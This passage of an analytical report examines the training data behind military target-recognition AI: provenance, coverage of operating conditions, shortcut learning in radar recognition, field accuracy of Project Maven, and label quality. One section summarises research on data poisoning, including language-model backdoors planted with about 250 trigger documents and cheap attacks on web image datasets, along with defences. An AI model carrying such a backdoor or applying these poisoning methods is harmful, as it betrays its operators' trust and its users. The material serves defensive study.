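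It may still be possible to check provenance without full access to the data. An army that buys fuses seldom watches the manufacturer cast the metal, but accepts a certificate and keeps the right to audit. The platform's operators could likewise give each departing firm a signed statement containing the hash of the dataset version, the filters and settings used, and the hash of the finished model. If they also published the single hash that represents the whole dataset, they could later prove to an accident investigator that it included a particular frame, without showing the other frames. They could also publish counts of images by season and sensor, which would reveal little to an enemy. An assessor whom both governments trust could check a random sample of labels. The "joint assurance" in the declaration might come to include such measures, but the terms made public so far deal mainly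 with access and secrecy.

The partner should test the model as well as check the data's provenance. Good results on the partner's own recordings would be the best evidence available to it, but Britain wanted access because it has so little footage of Russian launchers under nets. A test set made from the platform's own frames would share whatever faults the training frames have.

When Ukrainian editors correct a label, such as one on a wooden howitzer, a firm that trained on the previous version needs to know, possibly years after leaving. The dataset also keeps growing. The ministry says that a detector trained on it already processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA and finds 70% of enemy targets. If annotators merely accept that detector's boxes when they label new frames, the targets it misses will go unlabeled in the next version of the dataset. The 70% figure will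 then overstate the detector's performance, because nobody counts a target that both the detector and the annotator missed. The remedy is to record whether a person or a program proposed each label.

Ukraine also takes a risk, because the platform's operators may be unable to examine the history of a partner's starting model. The finished product then combines two histories, and neither side can see both in full.

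### People in the data

Infantry are one of the target types, so the dataset contains images of people, some of whom the drone or the artillery presumably killed soon afterwards. None of them agreed to appear in it. The stated reason for anonymising the data is to protect Ukraine's own personnel. A small thermal silhouette alone identifies hardly anyone, which limits the harm to privacy, but combined with an exact time and place it could identify a soldier to his unit or a farmer to his neighbours.

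A change of purpose seems the more serious concern. *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, a British government announcement, describes a pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor. The sensor will first be used to protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors", and the government suggests airports, prisons and railways as later users. The cable takes no photographs, but data that Ukrainians collected to resist an invasion would still help the British state watch demonstrators. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exemption for national security and defence, which a railway company would struggle to claim. A limit on purpose belongs in the licence field, but once a model has been trained on the data, the limit survives only if somebody attaches it to the model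 as well.

Provenance also matters for people whom the dataset mislabels. A figure marked "infantry" may have been a civilian or a surrendering soldier, whom the laws of war protect from attack. If a prosecutor or journalist later establishes the facts, editors can use the recorded time and place to find every frame of that person. The frames are easy to delete from the dataset, but removing their influence from a trained model generally requires retraining it.

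### Pretrained models of unknown origin

Most recognisers start from a pretrained model and are trained on battlefield frames only afterwards. Often nobody outside the company that made the pretrained model knows what data went into it. For example, OpenAI trained CLIP, an influential model that matches images with text, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and never released the collection (2021).

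Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the debate about military dangers of large commercial models had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had neglected how armed forces were already using AI in intelligence, surveillance and targeting. A central concern was the training data, which they thought caused two problems in these uses. Commercial models have absorbed personal information from the web, which can help anyone, including an adversary, find and track people. And since outsiders can influence what is on the web, an army that builds on such a model gives its enemies a new way to attack its systems. *Mind the Gap* concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems, and personal data, separate from commercial models altogether.

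Separation reduces performance, and a worse recogniser also endangers people. A team with 50 pictures per vehicle cannot train a good recogniser from scratch. But a recogniser for drones is a small model, so a defence ministry could pretrain one on satellite and aerial imagery whose source it knows, and lose only a few points of accuracy. Language models for decision support need so much text that few ministries could assemble enough from documented sources, so the choice is mostly between accepting a model with an unknown history and doing without one.

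Governments have largely chosen to accept commercial models whose training data are of unknown origin. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required companies that place new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they collected from. The Act exempts purely military systems, but a defence buyer can still read the summary for a commercial model. However, a list of domains is too coarse to reveal a few hundred planted pages. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data for its OLMo language models, so companies that don't disclose the origin of their data are making a commercial choice rather than facing a technical barrier.

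### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data. An attacker may use it to make the model worse in general, which its developers will probably notice in testing. An attacker can also use it to plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a visual pattern, and then it does what the attacker wanted. Testing on held-out data without the trigger does not reveal the backdoor, because the model still scores well.

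*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, presents evidence that the number of documents an attacker needs to poison a language model stays roughly the same as the training set grows. Many researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control some percentage of the data, which would make the largest datasets the safest because poisoning them would take the most documents. Alexandra Souly led the team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 created the backdoor at every size, even though the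 largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Random inspection is very unlikely to find such a small share of the documents. If the largest model's text came to 260 million documents of average length, an auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250.

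The result has limits. Gibberish is easy to provoke and fairly harmless, and the study did not establish that subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code, would be as easy to implant. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. An attacker must also get the documents past any filtering and into the training set, and later training may weaken a backdoor. The finding is about text and may not apply to images.

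Research on image models supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis found that altering 300 examples in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%, was enough to put a backdoor in a CLIP-style model. Many web datasets are distributed as lists of addresses, and the picture at an address can change after the curator has checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, estimated that an attacker could have controlled the same proportion of LAION-400M, an earlier list of 400 million images, for $60.

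### Which defences provenance supplies

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued voluntary joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and gradual distribution shift. The agencies advise organisations to use reliable sources, record the data's history, check hashes whenever data are stored or moved, and have trusted people sign each revision. For web datasets, they recommend that curators publish a hash with every address. This defeats the swapped-picture attack because a changed picture no longer matches its hash.

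Much of the benefit of provenance comes before training. A team that knows the source of each file can reject sources it has no reason to trust and have inspectors check files from doubtful sources instead of a random sample. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage, limiting how many any one website may contribute also makes sense. Such a limit is less suitable for a battlefield dataset, because a single drone crew may supply thousands of valuable frames.

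A known source also makes a more mathematical defence possible. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a dataset into separate parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part. With a provenance record, an army could make each part from a different group of drone crews. If 50 models vote and 38 choose "launcher" against 12 for "lorry", each corrupted group can move at most one vote, so changing the result takes at least

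(38 − 12) / 2 = 13

corrupted groups. The guarantee holds whatever the attackers did to their own images. The price is that each model learns from a fiftieth of the data and will usually be less accurate, and a small drone has no room for 50 models. It seems better suited to checking a dataset on the ground, where a group whose model keeps disagreeing with the others deserves a closer look.

After an army discovers an attack on its training data, it can use the provenance record to identify which contributor supplied the bad files, what else that contributor supplied and which models to retrain. Without a record, it may have to discard the entire dataset.

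None of this stops an annotator with valid access from lying, although a signature on every label raises the risk of getting caught. It also doesn't detect physical deception, such as decoys. If a Russian unit builds a convincing wooden howitzer and a Ukrainian drone films it, the frame is authentic, the file is unaltered, and the recorded time, place and sensor are correct. Somebody will discover that the howitzer is fake only by getting a second view of it, perhaps from a radar or from soldiers who reach the field.

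## Coverage: whether the data match the conditions of use

Coverage is the share of the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and of their combinations, that a dataset contains. A dataset can have poor coverage even if every frame is authentic, unaltered and fully documented, because all the frames may come from the same sunny field. Coverage depends on the ODD as much as on the data. A set of 100,000 summer images may completely cover an ODD of "summer, open farmland", but only half of one that adds winter.

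Coverage differs from both the size of a dataset and its balance, which is how evenly the examples are spread over the conditions. Filming the same field for another hour makes the dataset bigger but leaves its coverage the same. A dataset with 99,999 images of summer and one of winter includes both seasons, but a recogniser will learn almost nothing about snow from a single picture.

Gaps in coverage are often hard to notice because they involve combinations, such as an object in a particular setting. *Coverage*, a documentation page for the dataset-checking toolkit DataEval, describes a collection with enough images of cows but only one or two of cows on beaches. An ordinary check of the metadata would probably miss this, so the toolkit looks for images that have too few similar images in the collection.

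### The Air Force's missile test

The best-known military example of a coverage gap dates from 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recogniser, reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at first, when its sensor viewed the scene at a slant and there was only one surface-to-surface missile to find. When it had to find several missiles using data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried that the program gave its answers about 90% confidence, which he blamed on the training data.

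His account is an official's remark at an event, not a published experiment. Nobody outside the project knows how many images the 25% is based on. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the angle may not fully explain the low score. The program is also long out of date, and its score does not indicate how well a current recogniser would perform.

The misplaced confidence is less dated, because it has a likely cause in how classifiers still work. Most of them compute a raw score z for each class they know and convert the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

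confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

Softmax converts scores of 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank" into a confidence of about 94% in "launcher". The formula uses only the scores, so the percentages across the known classes always add up to 100%, even when the training set contained nothing like the picture.

### Counting combinations

Engineers could have found the missing viewing angle by going through a list of conditions. Software testers do this systematically with combinatorial testing. Nearly all failures in ordinary software come from interactions between only a few components, so testers try every pair or triple of settings instead of every complete combination.

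Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted the idea to datasets. The team included Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a specialist in software failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the formal definition. Let U_t be the set of all valid combinations of t values, each from a different condition, and D_t the set of those that appear in at least one example of the dataset D. The coverage is

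CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|.

Suppose a drone's ODD has two seasons (summer and winter), three backgrounds (field, forest and town), two viewing angles (oblique and overhead) and two levels of occlusion (in the open and partly hidden). The team has images of every combination that uses the oblique angle, but no overhead images.

| What the team counts | In the ODD | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
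| Single values (t = 1) | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| Pairs (t = 2) | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Triples (t = 3) | 44 | 28 | 64% |
| Full combinations (t = 4) | 24 | 12 | 50% |

The seven missing pairs are "overhead" with each of the two seasons, three backgrounds and two levels of occlusion. Every row describes the same gap, but it looks minor in the first row and very large in the last. So a supplier who advertises "89% coverage" without stating t has told the buyer very little.

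The measure also does not account for the amount of data. Six well-chosen images could contain all 30 pairs, but six images are too few to train a recogniser. Lanus and Freeman (2025) acknowledge in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the early measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although its frequency affects what a model learns.

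An army usually has a more specific question than how much of the ODD a dataset covers: will a model trained on one dataset work where the next mission is? Set-difference coverage compares two datasets directly. If S is the training set and T a sample from the new area, it is the share of T's combinations that S lacks:

SDCC_t(T, S) = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|.

If a winter mission takes images only from straight overhead, those images contain 17 pairs, and the dataset above lacks six of them (35%). If the same mission takes them at an oblique angle instead, the dataset lacks none. Overall pair coverage is 77% in both cases, so it would not help the commander choose between them.

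Lanus and her team tested this on images of aircraft in California. A model trained on images from the south of the state lost accuracy in the north, but a model trained on northern images did not lose accuracy in the south. According to slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), the northern images contained 98% of the pairs in the southern ones, while the southern images contained only 88% of the northern pairs. This difference is consistent with the accuracy results, but one comparison between two regions is weak support for a general rule. A later experiment is more useful to a team with a small budget. The researchers added a few images from the new area to the training set, and accuracy rose more when they chose images that filled the gaps than when they chose the same number at random.

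### Which conditions belong on the list

Cody and colleagues used handwritten digits to answer critics who argued that combinatorial coverage has no relation to a model's errors on natural inputs. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on other digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They counted a rotated image as covered if the training set contained every pair of values in it. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered images correctly and 18% of the uncovered ones.

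That difference is real, but the network still got only 21% of the covered images right at 90 degrees, compared with 99% of upright digits. The team had not listed rotation as a condition. They had listed the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and a cruder measure of general appearance that changes with rotation. When they left out the measure of appearance, coverage no longer correlated with error. A dataset can therefore score 100% for coverage even when the list omits the condition that matters.

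Engineers can test which conditions matter. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that removes one combination of conditions from the training data while keeping the set the same size, trains a model from scratch, and compares its results on test images with and without that combination. On satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. Season affected only how many it found. The satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither, which seems odd after the Air Force test, but satellites presumably look mostly downwards, so the angle varied less. A list of important conditions from one task may therefore be wrong for another.

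Engineers must also choose how to divide continuous conditions such as altitude into intervals, or bins, before they can measure coverage. The number of combinations grows quickly with each variable. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a neural network that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Four of its five input variables, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 bins, already make more than 6 million combinations. The team's 1.97 million recorded states would cover less than a third of these even if each fell into a different combination.

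The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness", but it has not specified how to show this. Stefani and colleagues propose removing combinations of conditions that are physically impossible or cannot lead to a collision, then requiring at least one example in every remaining bin. In their case study, this cut the space by about 60% and produced a list of the empty bins. They call coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee, since a single example may miss a fault in its bin. The method is also harder to apply to target recognition than to collision avoidance, because the laws of motion determine which encounters are dangerous, but there is no equivalent way to list how a target might be hidden.

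### How much a clean test proves

Once a team has test data for a condition, it can put a limit on the failure rate there. The calculation is the same as for the chance of missing a rare condition in n flights, with failures in place of conditions. If a recogniser gets through n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

So 300 clean trials give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

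The limit holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Suppose testers carry out 1,200 clean trials of the drone in the example, all at an oblique angle. They can put the failure rate for oblique views below 0.25%. If half the drone's missions look straight down, the most these trials can establish about the overall failure rate is

0.5 × 0.25% + 0.5 × 100% ≈ 50%.

The testers may have good reason to expect better than that, but it has to come from somewhere other than these trials.

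Pooling trials can hide a weak spot even when the data cover every combination of conditions. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of the 24 full combinations, the team needs 300 trials without a failure in each, or 7,200 in total. Adding day and night to the ODD doubles that to 14,400. If the team spreads only 300 trials across all 24 combinations, with no failures, it can claim the 1% limit for the average mission but not for, say, winter forests seen from above, where it had about 25 trials.

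The mix of test data matters in another way when targets are rare. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. In an area with 10,000 objects, 100 of them targets, it marks 95 of the targets and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%.

On a balanced test set, with as many targets as other objects, 95% of the same recogniser's alarms would be right. Developers have good reason to balance a training set, because the model needs enough examples of each class. But an operator who reads the balanced test result as the chance that an alarm is real will greatly overestimate that chance in a district full of farm vehicles. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for even half of the alarms there to be right.

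### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no dependable link to it in the world. The usual illustration is a story, told for decades in several versions, about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. Nobody has found a record of the experiment, so it is only a thought experiment. In the story, the network did perfectly on held-out pictures but failed in use, because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

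It works well as a thought experiment, and the coverage measures show why. If the label counts as a condition, single-value coverage is 100%, because the photographs include both labels and both kinds of weather. But they include only two of the four combinations of label and weather, since no picture shows a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud. Without those combinations, "tank" and "cloudy" fit every picture in the collection equally well, including any held out for testing, so the test cannot reveal which one the network learned.

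One documented case is MSTAR, a collection of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten types of military vehicle, released in the late 1990s by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes it as the standard benchmark for SAR recognition but also notes its weaknesses. Developers usually train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees, and recent networks score about 99% on this test.

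In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel image in both training and testing, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. The network still chose the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Specialists already knew about the basic effect. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well because the training and test images shared the same clutter, the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle.

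This may show only that the ground contains a clue, not that a normally trained network uses it. The vehicle alone is enough for accurate classification, since a network that saw only the central part of each image scored 98.5%.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tested normally trained networks. They divided each image into clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S) and replaced different regions with faint noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the regions in brackets are visible. The contribution of the clutter, called its Shapley value, is a weighted average of how much the score rises when the clutter appears:

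φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)].

Across eight networks, the clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution, though the exact shares depend on what the researchers put in place of the hidden regions. The network with the best test score, 98.2%, had the highest share, so a team that chose its network by test score would have picked the one that relied most on the clutter.

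MSTAR's backgrounds are all flat grassland, so it is less obvious how they give a clue to the vehicle's class. Li and colleagues note that the height, density and moisture of vegetation affect radar echoes. They found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between classes, and that these differences were much the same in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on background clutter, though the large networks still used its texture.

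### A test in new scenes

ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, was designed partly to avoid MSTAR's weakness. Its standard test splits the images at random between training and testing. On that test, Shaya's network still got 63.3% right with the vehicle removed from the image, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Including several scenes evidently doesn't prevent the problem if the same scenes appear in both training and testing.

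The collection also has a split by scene. Shaya trained a network on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Its accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. When he blanked out everything outside a square around the vehicle in both the training and test images, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. So the original network had used the ground around the vehicle, which lowered its accuracy when the ground changed.

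But most of the drop remained, perhaps partly because the square was much larger than a typical vehicle and still included some ground. The limited training data may also have contributed, since the two training scenes supplied only about 20,000 images and one of them showed just 11 of the 40 vehicles. Whatever the causes, a team that saw only the 96.8% would have had no warning of the drop.

Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, matched Shaya's network on the full images of both standard tests but scored four to six points higher with the vehicle removed, which suggests that it picks up more from the background. The comparison between the two networks is provisional because Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that used one training recipe for each model. However, he repeated each result three times with different random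 starting points, and the MSTAR finding agrees with two decades of earlier work.

Developers should therefore hold out whole scenes, sites or collection campaigns rather than a random selection of images. A random selection measures how well the recogniser does on more pictures from the same days in the same fields, which is seldom what a commander wants to know. Shaya also recommends publishing the background-only and vehicle-only scores next to the normal one, which requires two extra training runs. If a recogniser does well on pictures without vehicles, the data or the test is flawed.

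### When only some vehicles have the right view

Shaya used the same collection to measure how accuracy changes when training and test images come from different viewing angles. ATRNet-STAR has images from four depression angles (how steeply the radar points down): 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He gave every network 230 images per vehicle type and changed only the angles they came from. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Adding images from other angles did not help, because the total was fixed and fewer images could come from the most useful angle. A network tested at 45 degrees scored 71% after training at 30 degrees alone and 64% after training at both 15 and 30. The result might differ with far more images at every angle.

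Shaya's most worrying experiment is closer to how armies collect data, since they more often have overhead images of only some vehicles than of none. He trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees and of ten other types at 15 degrees only, then tested it at 60. Adding the 60-degree images of the 30 types lowered accuracy on the other ten to 9%, from 22.4% when the network had trained on no 60-degree images at all.

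The probable reason is another shortcut. The network seems to have learned that any image that looks as if it was taken from 60 degrees must show one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle, and it assigned 89.5% of the images of the other ten types to those 30. It correctly identified 68.6% of the images of the 30, so a user might well conclude that it could handle steep views. An army that films 30 of its enemy's vehicle types from above and fields the recogniser straight away could therefore be worse at recognising the other ten than before. The army should count the pairs of vehicle and angle in the dataset, because a list of angles alone would look complete.

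### Snow, jungle and camouflage

Evidence from real operations is much rougher but supports the same conclusion. Project Maven began in 2017 as the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to drone video, and much of its early training footage came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that the recognisers' accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. She said that in Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage.

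The US military then gathered satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the recognisers. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10% and 30%, began to recover, though this took time. Manson doesn't explain how the scores were calculated, and her figures come from interviews rather than a published test. The recovery is still good evidence that missing data caused much of the failure, because it followed retraining on new images. The delay matters because a force may need its recognisers most in the first days of a war.

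Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The comparison with analysts may not be reliable. Manson says that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy partly because it lacked a human baseline, and it is unclear whether the analysts and the software were given the same images. The figures also predate the latest models. Still, an officer who knew only the overall figure would have expected the system to be about twice as accurate in bad weather as it was.

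More recent evidence from a Ukrainian drone maker concerns camouflage more than weather. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, not a measurement. The Ukrainian defence ministry reports 70% for its own detector, but the two figures describe different systems. Matviyuk considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles have to leave cover. The same recogniser can therefore perform better during an attack than in the quiet weeks before it.

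Manson reports that the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and later demonstrated a recogniser that could identify a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy was still disappointing in some conditions. On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Developers could add images taken through wet lenses to the training set, but a second camera may be a better remedy, because training cannot restore the part of the picture that water has blocked.

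### Whether any dataset can cover a war

One could object that coverage is a hopeless aim. Holland Michel describes conflict as harsh, changeable and adversarial, and an ODD for it could easily list 20 conditions with three possible values each. That makes about 3.5 billion combinations, more than any army could film. The list would also omit conditions that nobody had thought of. For example, no engineer would have listed turret cages before crews began welding them on.

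The same 20 conditions have only 1,710 pairs of values, and a team could realistically collect data for those or fill some of them by simulation. Covering the pairs may not be enough, because the finding that most failures are caused by a combination of only a few factors comes from ordinary software, and nobody has established it for recognisers. No coverage score can answer the point about cages.

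Defenders of the approach can reply that the dataset doesn't have to cover the whole war if the army uses the component only in the conditions the dataset covers. Lanus, Lee and Freeman consider a client with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. Depending on the measured gap in coverage, the client could use the model, switch to another one with better coverage, warn a person to monitor it in conditions missing from its training data, or collect data and retrain. Shaya proposes a similar rule for radar. Before accepting an identification, software would compare the image's depression angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle, and pass the image to an analyst if the difference is large.

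Such rules are attractive because they don't require a better network. Instruments usually record the date, altitude, camera and viewing angle, so a simple program can check them against the training records, even when the recogniser's own confidence is 90%. But restricting use has a military disadvantage, and commanders under pressure may ignore the restriction. It also works only for conditions that something other than the recogniser can measure, so it would miss a new kind of netting, which the flight log doesn't record.

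In those cases the army would have to detect unfamiliar inputs from the image itself, and the reply is much weaker there. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside the distribution they were trained on. The report adds that shifts often happen gradually, as when dirt builds up on a sensor, and that even a sensor software update can cause one.

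An imperfect detector can still reduce the error rate. In a hypothetical case, 10% of frames are unfamiliar, and the recogniser is wrong on 5% of familiar frames and 75% of unfamiliar ones, giving an overall error rate of 12%. If a detector withholds half of the unfamiliar frames and mistakenly withholds 5% of the familiar ones, the error rate on the remaining frames falls to about 9%. If a log entry identified every unfamiliar frame and all of them were withheld, the rate would fall to 5%.

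Somebody must also decide what happens to the frames that the detector withholds. An analyst can look at them again, but a drone in the last seconds of its flight may have no link to an analyst. The only safe response is then to abandon the attack, and the drone's designers have to build in that option before launch.

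## Labels: whether the recorded answers are right

Every count of coverage relies on labels. A count of howitzers in snow is right only if the objects that annotators marked "howitzer" were howitzers. A label is someone's attempt to record the ground truth, which is what was actually in the scene.

Labelling can fail in three ways. A slip is a mistake that the annotator would correct on a second look at the same image, such as a box round the wrong lorry. In an unknowable case, the image does not show enough to determine the right label, although somebody standing next to the object would know it. A bad category names something that the sensor can never show, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group.

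### A pickup truck and a man with a long object

Suppose a drone films a white pickup truck from 300 metres away. The annotator means to choose "pickup" from a menu but clicks "armoured vehicle" just below it. A reviewer who opens the frame will fix this slip in seconds.

In another frame, the truck is carrying something long under a sheet, which could be a heavy machine gun or a bundle of pipes. Reviewers can't tell which from this frame, however long they look. If their instructions force them to choose, the label records a guess, so a better list of options would include "pickup, load not visible". A second drone flying lower might show which it is.

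If annotators can choose only between "civilian vehicle" and "enemy vehicle", the image may not show which label is right. A farmer and an armed group may drive the same model of truck in the same colour, and a sharper camera would not help to distinguish them. Annotators will fall back on what they can see, such as whether the truck is in a convoy, and the recogniser will learn to detect convoys. By contrast, "pickup with a mounted gun" is a sound category because a camera can show the gun.

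The same distinction applies to images of a person carrying a long object. An annotator who tags the wrong one of two men has made a slip. If the man is only 20 pixels tall in a thermal image, a rifle, a spade and a tripod may look the same, so the correct label is unknowable. People also mistake other objects for weapons without any software. In July 2007 the crew of a US Apache helicopter in Baghdad killed a group of men, including two Reuters employees, after taking a camera for a weapon. "Combatant" is a bad category for labelling images even when a rifle is clearly visible, because civilians in some regions customarily carry arms, as CIGI's example showed. A fighter who has just surrendered may also look much as he did a minute earlier, but the laws of war now protect him.

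The boundary between an unknowable case and a bad category depends on the sensor. A uniform identifies a soldier at ten metres, but not in a thermal image taken from 800 metres. If even the best image developers expect from the sensor wouldn't show which label is right, they should change the category.

A recogniser may be able to use clues that people miss. For example, an armed group's trucks might sit lower on their springs because of the weight they carry, and a developer with pictures of captured trucks could train a model to detect this. Labels from captured trucks are better than guesses from the air, but a truck carrying cement may also sit low, so the developer would have to show that the clue works in new places and isn't a shortcut. A simulator doesn't solve the problem either. It avoids labelling slips because the label is set when the object is drawn, but its programmers can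 still give it a bad category.

### Agreement between labellers

The usual check on labels is to give two people the same images and compare their answers. The share of images on which they agree can be misleading when one answer is rare, because two people who hardly ever choose "launcher" will agree on most images even if they choose at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this:

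κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of images on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each gave out the same number of each label at random. Suppose each labeller marks 10% of the images "launcher", and they agree on 90% of all images. By chance, both would choose "launcher" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of images and both would reject it on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so p_e is 82% and

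κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Kappa is much lower than 90% because most of the agreement is on images that neither labeller marks as launchers. Out of 1,000 images, both labellers mark 50 as launchers, neither marks 850, and only one marks the remaining 100. So when one labeller marks an image as a launcher, the other agrees only half the time. If each had marked half the images as launchers, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

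On a common scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, 0.44 is "moderate", but they admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. Going through the 100 disputed images is more useful. The labellers will settle the slips at a second glance. Many of the other disputes will be over images whose correct label can't be known, and some will come from vague instructions, which may leave it unclear whether an empty launcher counts.

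Kappa measures how much annotators agree, and they can agree on labels that are wrong. If the instructions are to mark any pickup in a convoy as an "enemy vehicle", both annotators may follow them and reach a kappa close to 1. A bad category can have a higher kappa than a sound one such as "load not visible", because annotators will disagree about how much of a load they can see.

Some teams discard the disputed images, which makes the test too easy. Suppose a fifth of the images are unclear, and the recogniser is right on 97% of the clear ones and 65% of the unclear ones. The team will report 97% accuracy, but the accuracy on all images is about 91%, and the drone can't discard the unclear frames it meets in flight.

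### What wrong labels do to a test score

Suppose a recogniser chooses between two classes and has a true accuracy of a, while a share e of the test labels are wrong. If its errors are independent of the errors in the labels, its answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. The measured accuracy is then

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With 95% true accuracy and 5% label error, this gives 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 90.5%. A team that knows e can reverse the calculation:

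a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

Label errors of this sort lower a recogniser's measured accuracy and shrink the measured differences between recognisers. If 5% of labels are wrong, a recogniser with a true accuracy of 93% would score 88.7%, and a real gap of 2 points between two recognisers would appear as 1.8. An error rate of 5% is realistic. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used civilian test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

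The dangerous labelling mistakes are systematic ones that the recogniser has learned, like the one about tarpaulin-covered lorries. Suppose 5% of the images show pickups carrying water tanks, and the annotators have labelled them all "mounted weapon" in both the training and the test data. The recogniser repeats the mistake every time and is right on 99% of the other images. Its true accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 94%. Its measured accuracy is 99%, because the test counts its wrong answers on the water tanks as correct.

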